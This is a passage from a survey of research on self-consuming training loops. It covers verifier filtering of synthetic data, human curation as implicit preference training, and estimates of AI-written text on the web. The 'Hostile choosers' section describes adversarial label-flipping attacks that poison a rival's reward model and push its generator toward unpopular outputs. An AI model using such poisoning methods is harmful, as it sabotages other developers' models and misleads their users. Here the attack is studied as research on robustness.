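Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million synthetic examples was less accurate than the generator, which was trained on only 200,000 real ones. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through 54% of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues say this threshold is close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. But the generator is right 20% of the time, so its error rate is 80%, and the theory would require a verifier that lets through at most 25% of wrong answers. The filter worked better than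 predicted, perhaps because a wrong eigenvalue is often close to the correct value, while a wrong class label is the opposite of the correct one.

Filtered data from a weak model can still harm a stronger one. In a separate test with a 2% tolerance, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that was already 93% accurate on a million examples from the generator, which was about 66% accurate. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to between 76% and 87%, depending on how they selected the examples.

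For news summaries there is no exact check. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. It then summarised all the articles, and new copies of Llama-2 trained on selected summaries. The measure was ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated summary shares with the professional one. They compared four ways of selecting:

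- An oracle kept the summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores. Its best eighth produced a better model than all the professional summaries did.
- Llama-2 kept the summaries that it rated most probable. The resulting model was better than the generator.
- A fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, kept those that it rated most probable. This did about as well as random selection.
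- Random selection did worse than the generator at equal data size and nearly matched it with more data.

Llama-3, the stronger model, was the worse verifier. The measured p* ranked the two models in the same order, which is the best evidence for measuring p* in advance. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's ratings favoured examples that are easy to learn, whereas Llama-3's ratings were less closely related to the text Llama-2 wrote.

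Llama-2 could improve by selecting from its own output, although the matrix model could not. The matrix model chose among several answers to one question, while Llama-2 chose among articles, each with a single summary, and most of those articles were new to it. The selection therefore changed which articles the next model was trained on, which can help even if the summaries are no better. The oracle succeeded because it used professional summaries of every article, and a developer who has those could train on them directly.

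### What repeated filtering converges to

Over many rounds, a filter can have a much larger effect than in one. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, solve a case that shows why. The model is a bell curve with mean θ and a fixed variance σ². The verifier likes one value c best, and it keeps a sample x with probability exp(−(x − c)²/(2κ²)), so a small κ means a strict filter. The next model's mean is the average of the kept samples. Apart from sampling noise, this average is

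c + (θ − c) / (1 + σ²/κ²).

If κ equals σ, each new model lies halfway between the previous one and c. After ten rounds, less than 0.1% of the original distance to c remains. The true mean is not in the formula, so the model converges to it only if c equals the true mean.

Yi and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with a verifier that only accepts or rejects each synthetic label. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts labels that are close enough to the prediction from that estimate. Apart from sampling noise, each round of training on the accepted labels reduces the expected distance between the model and the centre by at least a fixed factor, which unfiltered training does not do. If the batches keep growing, the model converges to the centre.

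A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same limit. For a single weight, if the verifier accepts labels within one standard deviation of its own prediction, each round shrinks a small distance between the model's weight and the verifier's to about 29% of its previous size. The figure is 77% for two standard deviations and 97% for three, so a lenient verifier has little effect over a few rounds.

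Filtering can help at first and harm later because it pulls the model's estimate towards the verifier's centre, which may differ from the true value. Suppose the true value is 0, the first model's estimate is −1, and the verifier's centre is 0.3. If each round halves the distance to the centre, the estimates run −1, −0.35, −0.025, 0.14, 0.22, and continue towards 0.3. The model is almost exactly right after two rounds and then gets worse, though never as bad as it was at the start. If the verifier's centre were 2, the model would end up worse than it began.

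Keeping the original data slows this process but doesn't stop it. In an accumulate loop with equal batches, where round 1 is the fit to the real data, the same filter moves the model by only 1/(2k) of the remaining distance to the verifier's centre in round k. About 34% of the original distance remains after ten filtered rounds (rounds 2 to 11), and about 11% after 100. Under replacement, less than 0.1% remains after ten filtered rounds. Adding fresh real data, however, changes the end point. If a share f of each new batch is real and unfiltered, the model settles at (1 − f)/(1 + f) of the way from the truth to the verifier's centre. That is 82% of the way when a tenth of the new data is real, and a third when half is.

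### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 of these images. The verifier was a discriminator, a network that estimates how likely an image is to be real. In the main experiment, they trained it on all 60,000 images. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that the discriminator rated most realistic and trained the next model on those. They selected images separately for each digit because the digits that are easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated the selection.

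The images degraded severely without filtering. Filtering quickly improved the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), which then levelled off. The best model reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for the same kind of model trained on all 60,000 real images. Discriminators trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and quality declined with the weakest.

The improvement is large, but the verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the first model. When Yi and colleagues trained the first model on the same 60,000 images as the verifier, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the score. In this experiment, then, filtering improved the model only by passing on what the verifier had learned from the extra real images.

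In longer runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues also tracked a loss based on how well the model accounts for real test images. The loss improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for a model trained on all the real images. The inception distance kept improving in those later rounds, and the digits became sharper and cleaner. Yi and colleagues think the discriminator rejected too many of the harder kinds of digit because it judged each image separately and had no way to preserve variety.

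They also repeated the news-summary test over 15 rounds with a 135-million-parameter language model and an oracle that compared each summary with the human one. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, scores stayed near their starting value.

### How much data to keep in each round

Yang and colleagues ask how a developer should divide a fixed budget among the rounds. In their bell-curve example, each round adds sampling noise, but every later round shrinks that noise along with the rest of the distance to c. If each round halves the distance and keeps n samples, the squared error around c settles at 2σ²/(3n), whereas in an unfiltered replace loop it grows by σ²/n every round. Noise from early rounds hardly matters by the end, so it makes sense to keep few samples at first and more later. The best schedule multiplies the number of kept samples by 1 + σ²/κ²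 each round, so the number doubles when κ equals σ.

The argument extends to a wide class of models that learn by gradient descent. If the number of samples per round, n, stays constant, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model falls short of the best possible score by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the number grows, the model can come as close to the best score as the developer likes, and exponential growth is the most efficient schedule in the worst case.

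This was tested on school maths problems with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. The model wrote solutions, and only those with the right final answer were kept. The table shows accuracy on new problems at three levels of difficulty, for the largest constant and linear schedules tried.

| Solutions kept per round | Standard | One added condition | Two added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
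| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Growing linearly | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling did best at every level, but by a substantial margin only at the middle one. Linear growth was hardly better than a large constant amount. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images of digits, both kinds of growth beat constant amounts, and linear growth did slightly better than exponential growth at the higher noise level.

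Yang and colleagues report that with constant amounts of synthetic data, performance first rose and then fell, even though a reward model had filtered the data. Their theorem predicts only that performance stops short of the best score. They attribute the decline in the image experiment to overfitting, which the theory doesn't cover. Growing amounts of data gave a smoother rise, though some of those runs also declined after very long fine-tuning. None of this corrects a biased verifier, because larger batches only bring the model closer to c, regardless of where c is.

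### How strict the filter should be

A stricter filter leaves fewer errors in the data, but a filter can be too strict even when the developer can generate enough data and the verifier measures every error exactly. Sheen and Zhou (2026) show this for linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. In their setup, a model fitted to n real examples generates new labels, and the verifier accepts a label if it lies within a distance δ of the true value.

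A generated label's error combines the model's own error on that question with random noise added during generation. A label can pass a strict filter because the noise happened to cancel the model's error, and training on such a label helps make the next model more accurate. A label can also pass because the model was already accurate on that question, in which case it teaches the next model almost nothing.

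When the noise is large compared with both the threshold δ and the model's error, most accepted labels are of the valuable kind. The squared error passed to the next model then scales with the fourth power of δ divided by the noise level, so halving δ cuts the squared error to a sixteenth. When the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, the filter mainly selects easy questions. The error passed to the next model then stays about as large as before, however many labels the developer generates.

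Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to the sampling temperature of a language model. By this analogy, a developer who samples at a very low temperature and filters strictly mostly collects questions that the model could already answer. Too much noise is also harmful, because few labels pass the filter.

A stricter filter can increase the test error when the developer updates only some of the model's weights, a common way to save money. The frozen weights keep their errors, which act as extra noise when the developer refits the other weights. A stricter filter keeps fewer labels, so this noise averages out less. As the threshold tightens, the test error can therefore fall and then rise again. The sampling part of the error is smallest when the threshold is about as large as the error from the frozen weights.

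Sheen and Zhou also tested this on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. They fitted a linear model to 2,048 ratings, generated 32,000 noisy ratings for other sentence pairs, and accepted those within a threshold distance of the human rating. Of 11 thresholds between about 0.04 and 3.8, an intermediate one worked best, both when they refitted all the weights and when they refitted half. The theory predicts this pattern only for partial updates, so the full refit needs another explanation, and Sheen and Zhou point out that human ratings are noisy too. When they held the number of accepted ratings fixed at 3,048, a tight threshold did best, which suggests that much of the harm from tight thresholds came from leaving too few ratings.

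With a strict filter and enough noise, the first model's error shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a loose filter, the number of rounds needed to remove a fixed proportion of that error grows with the square of δ divided by the noise level.

### How little correct feedback is enough

A filter that only rejects wrong answers can't help with a question the model never gets right. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) add an outside source of answers for those questions. They prove that the source is good enough if some fixed share β of its answers is right, even 1%, and nobody has to know which ones.

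Each round of the procedure starts by sampling several answers to every question from the current model. For each question, an exact checker keeps a correct answer if there is one. Questions without a correct answer go to the outside source, whose answers enter the training set unchecked. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

The outside answers get the same total weight in every round, so each new one gets more weight as the number of unsolved questions falls. Eventually, a right outside answer outweighs the wrong answers to the same question from earlier rounds, and the model then gives the right answer at least occasionally. With enough samples per question, the checker finds it, and from then on the right answer enters the training set every round.

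If the developer sets the total weight of the outside answers equal to the acceptable error ε, the number of rounds needed is at most about

(log(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1.

The theorem requires 58 rounds to reach 95% accuracy with a source that is right 10% of the time. With 7,000 questions, it also requires about 170 samples per question in each round. If the source is right 1% of the time, these requirements rise to 570 rounds and more than 2,000 samples per question.

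Amin and colleagues call these requirements "nearly minimal", which is fair for the outside answers but not for the whole procedure. The checker must be exact, and the model must perfectly reproduce the mix of answers in its training data. The source must also maintain an accuracy of at least β on the remaining questions, which become harder every round. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that human experts could fail this condition, and suggest that experts might meet it by correcting the latest model's attempts. The theorem covers only the training questions.

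They tested the idea over five rounds with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using school maths problems with known answers (GSM8K) and short Python programs with unit tests (MBPP). The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training data | Maths | Python |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
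| Only its right answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Right answers, plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Right answers, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

Filtering alone turned a decline in performance into a gain, with results that matched or beat those from human solutions. Outside answers helped further in maths but made little difference in Python, where there were only 374 training problems.

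The outside source in these experiments was another copy of the original Gemma model, which made more attempts at each problem when it received fewer problems. In the version shown here, Amin and colleagues used the checker to select its right answers whenever it gave any. In a harsher version, half of the outside answers were wrong, and the maths score was still 43.8%. The experiments therefore show the value of an exact checker and of extra attempts at hard problems. They don't test a source that is right only 1% or even 10% of the time.

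### Exact checkers and learned judges

The largest gains all came from verifiers with access to the truth or to much more real data than the generator had. For some reasoning tasks, such verifiers are easy to obtain. A program can check each step of a formal proof, run code against unit tests, or compare a final number with an answer key. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer looks, so the program won't make the same mistakes as the generator.

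Exact checkers are still exact only about what they check. Yang and colleagues kept solutions with the right final answer whether or not the reasoning was sound, and a program can pass its unit tests and fail on other inputs. A perfect checker also does nothing to preserve variety. It keeps more answers to easy questions than to hard ones, and the rare cases can disappear from the training set even though everything in it is correct. (A detector of AI-written text is another matter, since it classifies where a text came from and not whether it is right.)

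Most writing has no exact checker, so developers use learned judges, either reward models or language models prompted for a rating. Random errors in a judge's scores do limited damage. Yang and colleagues argue that their results still hold if the scores contain noise that averages zero, because larger batches average it out. They leave biased judges for later work, although bias is the more likely problem. A judge trained on much the same text as the generator can share its errors, like the verifier in the example that kept 90% of everything, and it may also favour text that reads like a model's.

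Measuring p* would reveal such a judge, but it requires a sample of responses whose quality the developer already knows. Building that sample for proofs or sums only takes effort. For advice, jokes or short stories, the only reference is what people like, which isn't the same as correctness. If people disagree, there may be no single true value at which to centre the verifier.

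## Loops in which people choose which outputs are kept

When quality is a matter of taste, people usually do the filtering. The image generator Midjourney shows its users four pictures for each prompt, and they request a larger version of the one they like best. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns only from the chosen ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) finds that repeating this cycle of choosing and training trains models on people's preferences, even if nobody intends it to.

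### How choosing changes the next model

In each round, the current model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The person picks according to the Bradley–Terry formula extended to K options, so the chance of picking output x, with reward r(x), is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K outputs. Ferbach and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that learns the distribution of the picks exactly, so only the person's picks change what the model produces.

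A round multiplies the probability of x by its average advantage over random competitors x₂ to x_K:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × E[ K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K))) ].

This factor cannot exceed K. When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average of exp(r) over the model's current output, so the factor is close to exp(r(x)) divided by that average.

Suppose a chatbot answers in two styles that are equally common at first, and people's reward for the first style is higher by 0.1. In a direct comparison, they would pick the first style 52.5% of the time. When they have many outputs to choose from, each round of selection and retraining multiplies the odds of the first style by exp(0.1), or about 1.105, so after 30 rounds the odds are about 20 to 1.

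| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the favoured style | 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% |

If people choose between only two outputs each time, the same change takes about twice as long.

Average reward rises fastest when rewards vary most. For large K, the average of exp(r) grows in each round by the variance of exp(r) divided by its mean, which is also how average fitness grows under natural selection. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest value of exp(r) that the first model can reach. The average can't exceed that highest value, so the gains have a finite total. The variances therefore have a finite total too, so they shrink to zero. In the two-style example, the gain in round 31 is about a sixth of the gain in round 1.

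In the end, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. They keep the relative proportions they had in the first model, so outputs that people like equally well don't displace one another. With finite samples, however, sampling error in an ordinary replace loop would gradually remove some of them. The loop can't produce anything better than the best output the first model could give.

### The link to preference training

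Developers often train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They adjust the model to maximize its average reward r(x) minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model p₀. The optimal model gives each output x a probability proportional to p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

When K is large, each round of choosing multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), apart from a common factor. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)), which is the preference-training solution with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, and 100 rounds the same effect as β = 0.01. A developer sets β in ordinary preference training, but in the curation loop it falls automatically with each round, so the restraint weakens with each new model.

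The same arithmetic applies to deliberate preference training in several rounds. If each round penalises distance from the previous model, n rounds at penalty strength β are equivalent to one round at β/n. If every round penalises distance from the original model and the reward stays the same, rounds after the first change nothing.

### Adding real data

Fresh real data stop the favoured style from taking over. If half of each round's data are real and evenly split between the two styles, the favoured style settles near 52.5%. At that share, choosing adds about 2.5 percentage points per round and the real half removes the same amount. The table shows where the loop settles for other shares of real data, again with large K.

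| Real share of each round's data | Long-run share of the favoured style |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

If a share ρ of each round's data is real, no kind of output can fall below ρ times its frequency in the real data.

Keeping old data without adding fresh real data mainly slows the change. If every batch is the same size, the favoured style's share reaches only about 57% after 30 curated rounds, because each round shifts the mix less than the one before, as with any repeated bias. The share keeps growing, but would take more than a trillion rounds to reach 95%.

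Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for loops that include real data in every round. First, the average of exp(r) stays above its level in the real data. Second, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution if the share of real data, ρ, is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs to choose from. No output then becomes more than ρ/(1 − K(1 − ρ)) times as probable as in the real data. When K is 4, the limit is 4 times with 80% real data and 1.5 times with 90%, and the theorem gives no bound at 75% or below. The condition on ρ is stricter than necessary, since the two-style loop settles with far less real data, even when K is unlimited.

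With curation, the model stays near the real distribution but doesn't return to it. If the real data contain outputs with different rewards, even a model that matched the data exactly would move away again in the next round. Without curation, the model can return to the real distribution. The stability proof by Bertrand and colleagues required a synthetic share below one third. Ferbach and colleagues extend it to any share, provided the best available model is close enough to the real distribution.

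### An experiment with ten kinds of image

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as planes and cats. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 for further training, using rewards from a classifier that identified the correct class about 92% of the time.

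In the first test, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. The output collapsed to planes within ten rounds, which is unsurprising because the rewards for two images could differ by as much as 5.

The second test is more informative because its reward depended on how confident the classifier was, whichever class it recognised, and wasn't designed to favour any class. But classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

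A seemingly neutral standard, such as the confidence test, can favour some kinds of content over others, and so can people's choices if the choosers are unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues point to the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, whose ratings were used to train a reward model that selected images for another web dataset. According to the Simulacra documentation, the raters were mostly from rich Western countries.

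### People with different tastes

In the loops described so far, everyone shares one reward function. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random deviation to the reward of each output to represent differences between people and individual inconsistency. Without real data, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest average of exp(reward + deviation). If two styles have nearly the same reward, a small change in the rewards can reverse which one takes over. A share of real data above (K − 1)/K removes this instability.

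The deviations in this model are independent across the outputs on offer, as if a different person had scored each one, whereas a real chooser applies the same taste to all of them. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, model this by drawing one taste at random for each choice, and find that several styles can survive without any real data.

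A rare style can grow because the people who prefer it concentrate their choices on the few outputs that have it. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer style A and 40% strongly prefer style B, with a reward gap of 3 in each case. If nearly all outputs are in style A, people who prefer B will usually pick the one B output they see, while people who prefer A will split their choices among many A outputs, so B's share grows.

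This protection depends on how many outputs people see and how their choices are used. For two styles, the long-run shares follow directly from the choice formula:

| How the outputs are selected | Long-run share of style A |
|---|---|
| Each person picks from very many outputs | 61% |
| Each person picks from four outputs | about 70% |
| Each person picks from two outputs | 100% |
| One reward model, fitted to everyone's pairwise choices, does the picking | 100% |

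With only two outputs, B has no concentrated support, because it faces a single competitor. A wins about 59% of direct comparisons, so its share grows in every round, however strongly the minority prefers B. The reward model instead fails because it reduces the disagreement to a single gap of about 0.37 in favour of A, and choosing from many outputs then amplifies that gap.

Variety can also be lost when preferences are weak. Even when people choose from very many outputs, B, the style the 40% prefer, can survive only if each group's reward gap is above log(60/40), or about 0.41. With the gap of 0.1 from the earlier example, B disappears.

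Falahati and colleagues prove a more general version for large K. It assumes that the outputs each group likes best form separate regions, and that outputs outside these regions lose probability in every round. If the groups' tastes are far enough apart, each region keeps a share of the probability close to its group's share of the choices. They also show that this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise that maximises a product of the parties' gains. This adds little, because the weights are the groups' shares of the choices, and the mixture that maximises the product reproduces those shares.

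They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with up to five tastes, each favouring a different class. The table gives the entropy of the output over the ten classes, the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy (third column), and the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

| Equally common tastes | Entropy (maximum 2.30) | Equivalent number of classes | Inception distance |
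|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More tastes preserved more variety, but even with five, the output was far less varied than the original ten classes. Uneven groups preserved much less. With two tastes split 60/40, entropy was 0.79, and with a 70/30 split it was 0.04, about the same as with a single taste. In theory, the images preferred by a 30% minority should remain in the output if the tastes differ enough. Either the rewards were too similar in this experiment, or imperfect training caused an additional loss of variety.

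### Hostile choosers

The same equation describes sabotage if the second group chooses badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick unpopular outputs on a rival's platform. They show that the outcome depends on the covariance between the saboteurs' rewards and those of genuine users. If it is positive, average reward still rises to its maximum, but if it is negative, this is no longer guaranteed and the reward can fluctuate or fall.

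A test on CIFAR-10 used simulated users who preferred the classes in a fixed order, starting with planes. An attacker could reverse 20% of the preference labels. Random reversals made the results erratic, but the model still produced a fair number of images from the favourite classes. With carefully chosen reversals, the model eventually produced mostly images from the least popular classes.

The attacks canceled the benefit of curation in one round. The average reward was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5. The attacks were probably so effective because a reward model selected the images, and a few well-chosen false labels could change how it scored all the other images.

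Adding real data moved the class proportions back towards those in the real data, but not towards what users liked, so it can restore variety without restoring the effect of honest choices. Filtering out unusual choices may discard the genuine preferences of a minority. Wei and Zhang designed their attack to keep the false preferences close to the real ones, which makes the false ones harder to detect.

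### Models that learn from each other's users

A model trained on web data may also learn from outputs that people chose from a different model. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that exchange data in this way. They prove that both models converge if enough of each round's data are real and the loss functions are well-behaved, with a single minimum. They also calculate how the point they converge to shifts when one model receives more curated data.

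More curation can lower a model's reward even if the curated data push the model in a direction its users like. Suppose two models train on each other's outputs, and curation raises a popular feature of the first model by 1 and lowers a second feature by 1. The other model learns the change in the second feature and passes it back through its own outputs. In each round, this feedback adds 50% of the second feature's change to that feature and 90% of it to the popular one. The second feature's total change then settles at −2 and the popular one's at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the popular feature ends up lower than it would without curation.

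Zhang and colleagues give a similar numerical example, but repeated training with their numbers would never reach the resting point they analyse, because one combination of features grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models. The effect doesn't depend on this flaw, as the numbers above show.

In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Half of each round's data were real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images per round to the 8,000 that the warm-toned model already trained on. This raised the model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. The reward may have fallen simply because people with the opposite taste had chosen part of the added data. When the two models were strongly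 coupled, neither produced images that its own users liked.

Networked models that train on one another's output can also become more alike without any curation. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, find that this happens even if each model has its own source of real data.

### Tastes that follow the output

People may also come to like what they often see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users' preferences as moving slightly towards the average output after each round. Without real data, the loop can converge on any single output that starts with a large enough advantage. By then people's preferences have moved to match that output, so measuring their satisfaction would not reveal that anything had been lost.

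With enough real data, the loop has only one possible end point, whatever the starting preferences, but the proof's condition is extremely strict. Even if people barely distinguish between outputs, the synthetic share must be below about one sixth. If they choose as sharply as in the paper's main experiments, it must be below one part in ten billion.

The experiments used far more synthetic data than that. On CIFAR-10, with only synthetic data and users who initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the data were real, the classes stayed nearly even with either initial preference. These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the average output in each round. Fixed preferences would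 have produced much the same collapse.

Wei and colleagues also ask which real data a developer should collect. They wanted each of four classes to make up at least 8% of the output, and they assumed that real data from these classes was expensive to collect.

| Real data in each round | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, all classes equally | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| 80%, all classes equally | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
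| 33%, chosen to protect the four classes | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

Choosing the real data to protect particular classes met the target at about a third less cost than the even mix that also met it, but the developer has to know in advance which classes need protection.

### Evidence from language models

Few experiments measure both reward and variety as a language model goes through repeated preference training. Falahati and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 with two simulated groups of users who wanted texts of different lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the lengths of the model's texts remained. Length is easy to measure, but variety in length does not show whether content or style also stayed varied.

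*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat model that shows why such loops need new human choices. Its developers improved the model over many rounds, each with new preference data. Reward models trained on earlier rounds predicted later choices with an accuracy of only about 55–60% for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the new data improved predictions of later choices without reducing accuracy on older data.

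Other studies measure variety after a single round of preference training. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), all but one of the standard methods tested significantly reduced output diversity. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how this loss of diversity can harm users with different priorities. After ordinary reinforcement learning, drawing more answers from the model and keeping the best one made its scores fall relative to the untrained model's, because its answers had become too similar for extra attempts to help. Repeated rounds could make this worse, but neither paper tests that.

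### Useful training or loss of variety

The loop can improve a model without a reward model or a record of rejected outputs, and in the basic case average reward never falls. If people reliably prefer programs that run or pictures with the right number of fingers, losing the alternatives is the goal. Real data can even hinder improvement, because they preserve everything they contain, including mistakes that people would be right to reject.

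The objection is that the loop treats small differences in taste like large differences in quality. In an example from *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), people like one answer very slightly more than a second and strongly dislike a third. A model that reflected their preferences would give the first two about equally often, but one that only maximises reward always gives the first. In the two-style loop, a style that people like nearly as much as the other almost disappears after 30 rounds, while average reward rises by only 0.045. On this scale, when two outputs differ by 1, 73% of people prefer the better one.

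The number of rounds therefore matters a great deal. If two outputs start out equally common and one has a reward lower by 3, its share falls from half to about 5% in one round and to about one in 8,000 after three. With a reward gap of 0.1, three rounds move the split only to 57/43. A developer who stops early, or keeps the penalty tied to the original model, can remove most bad outputs and still keep most of the variety.

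With more rounds, choosing among outputs becomes less useful. A user benefits from seeing four outputs only if they differ in ways that matter to that user. Once the outputs all look alike, the user picks almost at random, and a developer who records the choice learns almost nothing about what people want.

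## Measurements of AI text on the web

Researchers choose how much of the training data is real in an experiment, but nobody labels web pages as human or synthetic, so they have to use detectors to estimate the synthetic share of the web. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74% of pages, mostly because the studies count different things.

### How many pages contain AI text

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web roughly once a month and supplies much of the text used to train language models. From 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, they sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of such pages contained text that AI had written or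 edited. The figure was 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The estimate doesn't distinguish pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished from pages that a chatbot wrote alone. Each forum thread gets a single score, so the estimate also doesn't show how common AI answers are on question-and-answer forums.

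Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center. They found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot. Part of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag 13–19% of all English pages if they skipped extracting the main text and kept short pages. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but 10% lies below it. Pew also used a different cut-off and did not correct for AI text that the detector missed.

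AI text is far more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. About 35% of newly published sites were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and because only 10–15% of pages carry a date, so Pew's figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages.

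The often-repeated figure of 74% comes from Law (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, a blog post for the marketing-software company Ahrefs. Ahrefs ran its own detector, which it was about to release to customers, on 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74.2% of them. Gandon (2026), in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, reports that 71.7% of the pages mixed human and AI text, 25.8% were purely human, and 2.5% were purely AI. The 74% therefore describes one month's new pages and includes any page with some AI text, however little. Later writers have described the figure less accurately. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, calls it a "projected figure" for newly indexed pages, though Ahrefs had counted existing ones.

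Counting every page that contains any AI text also makes false alarms more damaging. Suppose a detector checks 20 passages on each page and wrongly flags 5% of human passages. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly report AI text on about 64% of pages written entirely by humans.

Another marketing firm, Graphite, classified whole articles. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite examined 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two had been roughly equal in number since.

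| Source | Pages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot | AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same snapshot | AI-written or AI-edited text | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 snapshot | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
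| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Fully or partly AI-generated | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite's count | Articles, 2025 | AI-generated article | about 50% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

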